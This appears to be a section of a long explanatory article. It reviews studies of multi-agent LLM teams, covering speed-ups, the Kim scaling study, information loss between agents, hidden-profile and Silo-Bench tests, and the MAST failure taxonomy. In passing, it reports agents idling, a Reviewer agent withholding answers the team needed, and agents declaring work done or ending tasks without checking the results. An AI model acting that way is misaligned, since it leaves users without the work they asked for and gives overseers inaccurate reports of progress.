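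The theory was also right that teams with fixed assignments lose more time waiting for the slowest agent. But on these jobs the loss was only seconds per round, far too little to cancel their advantage.

Idle agents also cost money. On a mixed job, 45% of the replies from one Gemini team achieved nothing, and one idle agent said it would "stand by and cheer them on". On serial jobs, teams with fixed assignments used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

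Both experiments probably overstate how well the teams perform. The researchers split each job into functions, listed the dependencies and wrote the tests themselves, so the teams did not have to do this planning. The "central" arrangement had no lead agent that could divide the work badly or use up tokens. When a run did not finish in time, the researchers repeated it up to twice. This happened 91 times, always with self-organising teams, so the real gap between the arrangements is likely wider. A run also counted as complete once the agents reported all their subtasks as done, without a final check of the tests, so the speed-ups are weak evidence of quality.

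### Six kinds of work

Amdahl's law predicts how much sooner a task finishes, which matters only when somebody is waiting, but it doesn't cover the quality of the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, measures quality. It compares a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, usually with three workers, on six benchmarks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. It tested all nine on four benchmarks and eight on the other two, which makes 260 configurations across the five arrangements. Every arrangement had the same task prompts, tools and budget of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per attempt.

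The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Change, from best to worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +81% to +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +9% to −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +6% to −11% |
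| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +2% to −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software projects | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2% to −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39% to −70% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, using a team lowered the result by 0.3%, because large gains on one benchmark cancelled large losses on another. To explain the difference, Kim and colleagues compared records of what the agents did on the two benchmarks with the most extreme results, Finance Agent and PlanCraft.

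In the PlanCraft example, the task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid and crafts the wall, finishing in three steps. In the centralised team, one agent researches the recipe, a second checks the inventory and a third crafts the wall. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent does anything useful. The team uses the rest of its budget on messages that the task hardly needs, and it has to pass the recipe from one agent to another without losing a detail.

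In the Finance Agent example, a single agent researching a merger searches the news, superficially searches the filings that companies submit to the US financial regulator, and then follows leads one at a time. By the seventh step, it has still not covered enough of the topic. In the centralised team, one agent researches the regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effects on the companies' operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Each agent can do its part without knowing what the others have found.

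This is also why parallel work can improve quality as well as speed. An agent with a limited number of steps must leave some sources unread, and three agents reading at the same time leave fewer unread. Additional agents cannot add coverage on a task where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

The examples illustrate this explanation but do not prove it, and the Finance Agent results in the table complicate it. Independent teams still gained 57% on that benchmark, although their agents never communicate and an aggregator only joins their outputs. Most of the improvement therefore needed no coordination. Some of it may not have needed division either, because the benchmark scores answers against a list of expected points, and three joined answers may cover more points than one.

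Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, on which Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) are almost equal. They infer that dependence between steps matters more than complexity, which is plausible. The score is weak evidence, however, because it partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark. The paper also says that teams start to hurt performance at a score of about 0.40, but Finance Agent is above that point and had the largest gain of all.

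### The price of coordination

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3, which gives the overheads of 58% to 515%. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The exponent would be 1 if coordination work grew in proportion to team size, and close to 2 if every pair of agents conversed equally often. The measured value is nearer to 2. Extrapolating the curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but the main experiments did not include teams of that size.

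Kim and colleagues conclude from the curve that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. Their separate test of team size, with up to nine agents, is less clear-cut. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did best with fewer.

It is also doubtful that the budgets were equal. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent could take at most ten steps on a task, while a centralised team had three workers with three steps each in up to five rounds, or up to 45 steps in total. Their overall success rates were nearly the same, but the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the centralised team 21.5, so they could not have used equal numbers of tokens. The budgets seem to have been matched on only part of what the systems consumed. On Finance Agent, where the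 single agent ran short of steps, a larger allowance might have closed some of the performance gap.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. If one agent already solves 80%, a team can add at most 20 percentage points, but its overhead does not shrink.

The figure of 45% comes from a regression, an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations to predict a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the team. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

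0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score on the benchmark, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the paper converts to a score of about 45%.

The conversion suggests more precision than the data support. The average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a threshold slightly above the average should be higher than 45%. The 0.040 is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the threshold would move considerably if the true value were at either end.

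The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the paper suggests. There were only six benchmarks, and results for nine models on the same benchmark are not independent evidence about tasks. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the term that makes teams less useful as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant (p rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call saturation their most robust result, but the term that remains significant under the stricter test is the single agent's score by itself. Its coefficient is positive, which shows only that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents.

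The threshold does better as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the 16 model-benchmark combinations from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although Kim and colleagues also used both benchmarks to fit the equation. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), presents the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

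There are exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Above it, decentralised teams gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. The paper's breakdown by company also shows OpenAI's models rising from 46.5%, just above the threshold, to 79% on Finance Agent with a centralised team. The company figures do not add up to the overall average, so they are only weak evidence. Below the threshold, centralised teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, where one agent scored only 34.4%. A low starting score leaves room for improvement, but a team still needs a task it can divide.

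PlanCraft cannot separate these two explanations, because its tasks are sequential and the single agent also started above 45%.

If the threshold holds even roughly, a task that benefits from a team today may stop benefiting when a better model arrives. Kim and colleagues reran BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models that had the same score on a general index of capability. With GPT-5.2, a single agent answered 45% correctly and the best team 48%. The corresponding scores were 36% and 50% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 34% and 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. The best teams scored about the same with all three models, so they added more when the single agent was weaker.

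### Errors in the record and errors in the result

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot be an increase in the rate of wrong answers, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that rate would exceed 100%.

The figures come from the execution traces, the step-by-step records of each run. Kim and colleagues counted the tokens in them to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The measure is hard to interpret because it is highest for independent teams. Agents in these teams never coordinate, so the same paper finds no coordination failures among them.

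For finished tasks, the paper defines a second measure:

A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

P is the share of tasks solved, so A is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks on average and the single agent 46.6%, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often (63.0/53.4). Centralised teams solved 46.3% and failed about as often as the single agent (A = 1.01). Kim and colleagues put the range of A at about 1.1 to 1.3.

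Both measures favour centralised teams over independent ones, probably because the orchestrator reads the workers' results before they become the final answer, while an independent team's aggregator passes mistakes on. But an orchestrator that only brings a team back to the level of one agent gives little reason to use a team.

In the regression, trace-level error amplification predicted scores only in combination with the single agent's score. Amplified errors did more harm on tasks that one agent handled well, and this effect held under the stricter test.

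### How far the scaling study reaches

The regression explained only 37.3% of the variation in scores for held-out configurations (cross-validated R²). A simpler version that used just the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. The coordination measures that Kim and colleagues added, such as overhead and error amplification, therefore improved the regression's predictions only slightly.

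The equation was better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best one for 87% of the configurations held back from the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice. For all three newer models, however, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

Kim and colleagues also report that coordination hurts tasks with many tools more, but that effect too lost its significance in the stricter test. The sign of the coefficient is also puzzling because, taken literally, it means that the single agent, the most efficient arrangement, does worse relative to teams as the number of tools grows. On WorkBench, which had the most tools (16), the best team did beat the single agent, but only by about 6%.

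The study used only 20 tasks per configuration from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, because every attempt needs its own simulated computer. Each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the small average changes on these two benchmarks mean little. The nine main models all date from 2025 or earlier and were well behind the systems of late 2026, which are covered in the comparison of teams and single agents with equal resources. The study also used the same prompts for every model without tuning them for particular teams, so better prompts might help some arrangements more than others.

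The most important limitation here is that the experiment varied how the agents were connected but not their roles. It can show when several connected agents do better than one, but not whether a planner, a programmer and a reviewer do better than three generalists. The closest comparison is a small test of which agent should run on the stronger model. In centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored two to five points higher than the reverse, with all three companies' models.

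### Dividing by subject and dividing by stage

In the two traces, the PlanCraft team looks a lot like a role-specialised team. Its recipe researcher, inventory checker and crafter each do one kind of work, and the crafter needs what the other two produce. The agents in the financial team all do the same kind of work, searching and reading, on different material. Teams like MetaGPT divide a job by stage, which creates dependencies that dividing by subject avoids. The usual way of assigning roles therefore tends to produce the kind of task structure that gains least from parallel work.

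Adam Smith's pin workshop gained enormously from dividing its work by stage. It made thousands of pins a day, so all the stages could run at once on different pins, whereas a team writing a single program has to finish one stage before starting the next. If a planner, a programmer and a reviewer each need ten minutes, the program takes 30 minutes, which is no faster than one agent doing all three jobs.

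The team does speed up with a steady stream of requests, because the reviewer can check the first program while the programmer writes the second and the planner plans the third. It finishes 100 programs in 102 × 10 = 1,020 minutes instead of 3,000. Three generalists who each write whole programs would also need 1,020 minutes, because copies of a model, unlike Smith's pin-makers, do not get faster by specialising. The busiest would write 34 programs at 30 minutes each, and the generalists would need no handoffs.

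These experiments largely leave untested the other reason for splitting a task, which is that each agent has less to read. The programming subtasks were single functions, and the agents in the scaling study had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Search results and documents add to that, but one agent could probably have fit most of these tasks in its context window. Division may help more when a task's material does not fit in one context window. Sequential tasks could benefit too, because agents do not have to work at the same time for each to have less to read.

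Later work also suggests that the gains depend on the task. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as equals. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gained up to 13 points on the ProgramLab benchmark by changing only how the same ten agents were organised. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found that agents with no assigned roles did better when they shared their discoveries than when they worked separately, if they had plenty of computation and a clear measure of progress. Without those conditions, working separately could be better.

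## What is lost when agents pass information to each other

Suppose five agents work in a chain and each sees only what the previous one wrote. A user tells the first agent that hitting a wall ends the Snake game. If this rule survives each handoff with probability 0.9, it reaches the fifth agent after four handoffs with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the fifth agent reads the first agent's document directly, there is only one handoff and the probability is 0.9. If it reads the user's request, there is no handoff in which the rule could be lost.

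The loss is worse for a specification with many requirements. If there are ten, all of them reach the second agent about one time in three, but the fifth only about one time in 70. For a single requirement to reach the fifth agent with probability 0.9, each agent would have to pass it on with probability 0.974.

The example assumes that every rule is equally easy to lose and that no agent restores a lost one. A programmer agent would probably end the game at the wall anyway, because most Snake games do. But it cannot guess an unusual requirement, such as a snake that shrinks when it eats. The requirements most likely to be lost for good are therefore those that differ from the standard case.

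### Why a message cannot add information

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University turned this worry into a general argument against teams in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent would have in its context, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Because M comes from C and from nothing else, a standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

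I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The two sides are equal only if the messages keep everything in C that bears on the answer.

Tran and Kiela then extend the result to errors. Write Pₑ(X) for the lowest error rate that any method of answering could reach from X. It follows that

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

The proof starts with the best method of answering from the messages. A single agent that has C could write the same messages itself and apply that method, so it would make no more errors than the team. It might also find a better method that uses the rest of C. Therefore, no team that answers from messages can beat the best possible single agent.

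But the best possible single agent would make perfect use of its context, and language models do not. A chess position contains everything that determines the best move, yet players find better moves when they have more time or make notes. Similarly, a summary can lead to a better answer than the original if it is easier to use, even though it contains less information. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the part of the context that a model uses. The inequality shows that the messages M contain no more information about the answer than the full context C, but it does not compare M with C̃. When a context is long or full of irrelevant material, C̃ may contain so much less information than C that a team working from good messages does better.

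The argument also fails when an agent gathers new information. If the reviewer in the Snake team runs the game and sees it crash, its message contains a fact that was not in C. This alone is not a reason to use a team, because a single agent could run the game itself, unless it lacks access to the tool or the results would not fit in its context.

Computation does not appear in the proof. In practice, more reasoning often produces better answers, so a team that does several times as much reasoning can make up for the information lost in its messages. An experiment on handoffs therefore has to hold the amount of reasoning constant.

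### One agent and five teams with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela ran such an experiment with Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered questions from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require linking several facts. From MuSiQue, they used only four-hop questions. An example would be "Who is the mayor of the city that is home to the school attended by the founder of company X?"

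Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Prompts and final answers did not count. The single agent could use the whole cap in one call, while the teams divided it among their members:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, and workers take one step each in order.
- Subtasks: workers solve independent parts at the same time.
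- Roles: a Solver, a Fact Extractor, a Skeptic and a Second Solver all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, an aggregator then produced the final answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both benchmarks.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
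|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At token caps of 500 and above, the single agent had the highest average. Its lead over the role-specialised team was 3.7 points at 1,000 tokens and almost zero at 10,000. But the systems did not use equal amounts under the same cap. On FRAMES with a cap of 10,000, Qwen used 1,307 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and reached 26.3% accuracy. As a team with roles, it used 4,850, nearly four times as many, and reached 27.1%.

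The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek lost the most from teamwork. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, it scored 40.7% alone and 33.4% in its best team. On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to ten points higher with debate than as a plain single agent at every token budget. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to weigh several readings of the question before answering, it matched debate at 2,000 tokens and came within 1.5 points at 5,000.

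With a cap of 100 tokens, the teams clearly outperformed the single agents. Tran and Kiela exclude this case because no system can reason usefully in so little space, but the budgets were also unequal. The cap is only a guide in Google's interface, so models can exceed it. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 124 words of visible reasoning per question as a single agent and 469 in the sequential team. The teams' leads were smaller with the two open models, which stayed within the cap. On FRAMES, DeepSeek scored 42.7% in the team with roles and 36.5% alone, while Qwen scored 20.7% and 19.1%. Part of this lead may come from the agents' messages, which did not count as thinking and so gave the teams extra room to reason.

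The experiment provides little evidence about lost requirements, because every agent in the sequential team received the original question. However, workers did not see the private reasoning of the workers before them. Tran and Kiela examined the effect of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent dropped the correct answer in the same way in 9 of the 72, so an answer can get lost even without a handoff. More often, the team never found the answer. It considered about twice as many people, places and other entities and drifted away from the question.

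Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that a damaged context would favor the team over a single agent. They gave Qwen 1,000 tokens to reason about MuSiQue questions, then corrupted its reasoning text before it answered. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens or a mask symbol, the single agent stayed ahead. At 50% the two systems were close, and at 70% the sequential team was better. When they deleted text instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at 70%.

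Replacing most of a model's own thoughts with random words does not closely resemble giving it a long document or a crowded history. The most similar condition inserted irrelevant sentences on similar topics, and there the single agent outperformed the team throughout. The crossover shows that a team can be more robust in principle, but gives little reason to expect an advantage in ordinary noisy contexts.

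### When each agent holds part of the facts

In many teams, no single member has all the information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three ways communication can fail in such teams: the form of the message cannot carry what the reader needs, the sender leaves it out, or the reader receives it but uses it wrongly.

Agents can lose useful information when they pass on probabilities instead of the facts behind them. In one example, two agents check an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. They can settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but not by exchanging these estimates. In an experiment with similar orders, a formula that combined the agents' probabilities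 was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a final reader given the agents' specifications was right in all 60. The same loss can occur in a team building a Snake game if the tester reports only that the game is "probably fine".

Hidden-profile tests, which psychologists devised for human groups in 1985, examine whether senders leave facts out. The facts that everybody knows favour a wrong choice, and each member also holds a fact that nobody else has. The group can find the right choice only by combining these private facts, but nobody tells the members that their information differs.

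*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which agents must combine information divided among them. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, which can still be reached by its driveway.

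Across 15 models, teams chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right in 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best teams, at 67.1%, but this was 31 points below its result with full information. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts.

More rounds of discussion did not close the gap. GPT-4.1's teams reached their best result, 23.3% on three tasks, after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20. Larger teams also did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, although most team sizes had only five to seven tasks. In the weaker teams, agents agreed on East Town before anyone mentioned the private facts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found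 that premature agreement was much more common in failed debates than in successful ones.

Newer models do better but still fall short. Anthropic ran a four-agent hidden-profile test 400 times for each of several Claude models. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary, reads from Anthropic's charts that groups of most models were right in about 17% to 36% of runs and groups of Mythos 5 in about 85%. One agent with all the facts was almost always right.

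Hidden-profile tasks are a worst case for role-specialised teams, because the facts that all the agents share are chosen to mislead them, and the agents don't know that others hold different information. A planner that writes for a programmer can at least know from its role prompt that the programmer has not seen the request. This depends on the role prompts being right, and *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether an agent that writes role prompts for others gives each of them the information it needs.

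### When the facts arrive and agents cannot combine them

The facts in HiddenBench are single sentences, and once they were shared, the models usually drew the right conclusion. Large amounts of data are harder to combine. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the input of 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents without roles. The agents chose what to send and to whom. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open models, succeeded in 36.9% of cases on average, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9% and Qwen3-Next in 8.2%.

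The agents often communicated sensibly. When they looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient pattern. Many then stopped too early. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Of 301 classified runs, 148 failed. In 86 of these failures, more than half, at least one agent had demonstrably received all the data but combined it incorrectly, for example by submitting 619 instead of 620.

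*Silo-Bench* also tests the claim that teams help when the material is too much for one agent. It compares teams with a single GPT-OSS-120B agent that has all the data, and the input grows with the size of the team. On the easiest tasks, the single agent's success rate fell from 96.7% with the input for two agents to 20% with the input for 100, while the teams' rate fell from 82% to 10%. On the hardest tasks, the single agent's rate fell from 80% to 10% and the teams' from 41% to zero. Splitting up the input did not help, even when it was long enough that the single agent did badly.

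These team figures are uncertain because the paper's overall summary gives much lower ones for the same model (34.4% instead of about 62% for teams of two). In both versions, teams of every size score below the single agent. The measure is also strict because it counts the share of agents with the right answer, while a practical team needs only one final result.

An agent that fails to use complete information may still be able to reason about it. Chu and Shen sent a Qwen 27B agent a full table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, and it looked up the wrong value in 3 of 25 cases. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it got all 25 right. A short message takes fewer tokens to send, but the receiving agent may need extra tokens to decode it.

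### Decisions that no message contains

A handoff can include only what the sender already knows or has decided. Agents working in parallel make more decisions after the task is split, and these can conflict even if the handoff was perfect.

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, made this case in June 2025 in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). In Yan's example, a lead agent divides a clone of the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Passing the user's request to the subagents would prevent some of this, but in a real product the relevant details are scattered over a long conversation and the lead agent's tool calls. Yan therefore advises developers to share the full record of an agent's work instead of single messages.

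Even with that record, the bird and the background may end up in different styles because neither subagent sees the other's work. Yan argues that every action contains small decisions that nobody states. If two agents face 20 such decisions and have an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each, they agree on all 20 in only 36% of cases. The Gemini agents that disagreed about rounding in the same function had this problem.

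Copies of one model do not choose independently. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name. Shared habits make matching styles more likely, but they also cause collisions when agents need different names.

Yan's article offers examples but no measurements, and Cognition sells a product built on the single-agent design the article recommends. The argument is plausible for agents that write to the same output but weaker for agents that only read. In the research assistant that Anthropic described a day after Yan's article appeared, subagents may return contradictory findings, but the lead agent sees them all before it writes anything. Yan made a similar exception for Claude Code, whose subagents at that time mostly answered questions and wrote no code.

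Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that some teams now worked in practice. In the successful designs, one agent writes while others advise. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes Devin proposes, and 58% of these are severe. Yan still regards parallel writers as mostly impractical and notes that the impressive demonstrations, such as a web browser or a compiler written by many agents, had simple tests for success. That fits the debugging task of Mieczkowski and colleagues, which five equal agents solved every time. Agents can repair a conflict that tests expose, but no test reveals that a bird and its background don't match.

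Some agents avoid overwriting each other's work by keeping to separate files, but this does little to make the parts fit together. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build text adventure games for 12 hours. Two older models opened 876 and 980 requests to merge code and merged almost none of them. Newer models merged more, but they almost never touched files that other agents had written. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and had a high merge rate.

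### Ways to lose less

The simplest remedy is for every agent to read everything. M then equals C, and the data processing inequality no longer puts the team at a disadvantage. Li, Naito and Shirado tested a version of this on 18 HiddenBench tasks by attaching all of an agent's information to its first message. They compared it with a "secretary" agent that summarised the discussion after each round, and with a protocol called Exchange-then-Decide, in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the current favourite may be wrong, then sums up the evidence and votes.

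| Correct decisions on the same 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange-then-Decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents nearly solved the tasks when full disclosure was enforced, so they could reason about the facts once they had them. Asking them to share all information was much less effective, and in a separate test on three tasks it raised GPT-4.1's result only to 46.7%. The secretary helped GPT-4.1 so little because it could summarise only what agents had already mentioned.

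Agents can easily share everything they know when each knows only a few sentences, but this is much harder when each has read several files. Four workers' histories of 60,000 tokens each would total 240,000 tokens, more than fits in the 200,000-token window of Anthropic's research assistant. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points out that the limits that lead developers to use several agents often rule out full sharing. Agents that share everything also lose the lighter workload that was the reason for splitting the task.

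Yan reports that Devin's review works best when the reviewer starts without the programmer's history, because it questions choices the programmer took for granted and doesn't have to work with hours of accumulated text. This contradicts the 2025 advice to share full records, at least for checking. Yan's evidence is Cognition's own experience, though, and Song's fresh Opus reviewer did hardly better than one that kept the conversation. Song's texts were probably much shorter than the histories Devin builds up, which may explain the difference. The programmer still needs the full context after the review, to reject suggestions that go against the user's instructions.

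Structured documents reduce information loss but don't eliminate it. A template makes the sender less likely to skip items, and it can require facts where an agent would otherwise offer a conclusion. Later agents can also go back to the source. In MetaGPT, the Engineer can read the Product Manager's requirements directly from the message pool, so a requirement goes through only one handoff. But a template can't require information its designer did not foresee. Exchange-then-Decide is less rigid because it prescribes the kind of contribution each agent makes and lets the agent choose the facts. *Consilience* (2026) goes further with a system that decides during the discussion whether to ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop.

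Shared files let agents look up the original when they need it, without loading everything into each context. In *Silo-Bench*, however, they were no better than messages:

| Success rate | Direct messages | Broadcast to all | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The agents transferred about as much information through files as through broadcasts, and Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay in reasoning about the shared material. Each agent had to work out from the files what the others had done and what was still missing. No file had a fixed owner in these tasks, so they do not show how files would work in a team where each file has one writer.

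The receiving agent can also ask for what it needs, as ChatDev's assistant does before it answers. Chu and Shen measured the benefit of asking with one agent that held a table of service decisions and another that knew which error code mattered. In theory, if the first agent does not know the code, it has to send all K yes-or-no entries, or K bits. If the other agent names the code first, the question takes log₂ K bits and the answer takes one. For a table of 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of 64. When messages could contain only 64 tokens, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly with asking and 74 without it. With compact coding, the whole table fit into the message and the difference disappeared.

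Letting an agent ask for the information it needs helps only if the agent does ask. In the same exchange, the small model Gemma-4-E4B left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases. It answered 35 correctly, compared with 37 when the other agent simply sent as much of the table as would fit.

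## How multi-agent teams fail in practice

Teams also fail in ways other than losing facts from messages. CAMEL's two agents swapped roles or thanked each other until a limit stopped them, and gemma-4's Reviewer withheld answers that the team needed to test. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected failures from real runs and sorted them into a taxonomy called MAST, which several later studies use. They argue that teams fail because of how designers organise them, and not only because the underlying models are weak. If they are right, a designer can repair a failing team without waiting for a better model.

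### How the taxonomy was built

Six expert annotators analyzed 150 execution traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences, and started without a list of expected failures. They described the problems they found, compared them with problems in earlier traces, merged similar ones, and continued until they found no new kinds.

Such a list is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Three annotators therefore labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements, rewrote unclear definitions and tried again. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

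κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failures are rare. If two annotators each mark a given failure in 10% of traces, they will agree 82% of the time even if they mark traces at random (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they agree 98% of the time, κ is (0.98 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.89.

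The annotators reached a high agreement score of 0.88, so people who had worked on the definitions together could apply them consistently. This doesn't establish that the failures they marked caused a run to go wrong.

People could not read enough traces to compare many systems, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some examples to a language model, OpenAI's o1. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77, and it found about three-quarters of the failures that people had marked. The researchers used it to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. According to the NeurIPS abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the teams ran on GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models. These are all well behind the models of late 2026.

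### Fourteen failure modes

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps that are already complete | 15.7% |
| | Loses part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
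| | Does not ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information from another agent | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification, 23.5% | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |
| | Does not check the result, or checks only part of it | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |

These are shares of all the failures the model labelled, and a single run can contain several. Earlier versions of the paper give different shares, so figures quoted elsewhere may not match.

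ChatDev ignored an explicit requirement when it was asked to write Wordle, a game in which everybody guesses the same five-letter word each day. The first request was only for a standard Wordle game, and ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. The researchers then asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed list, but ChatDev used a fixed list again and added new errors. Clarifying the vague request was not enough to fix the problem.

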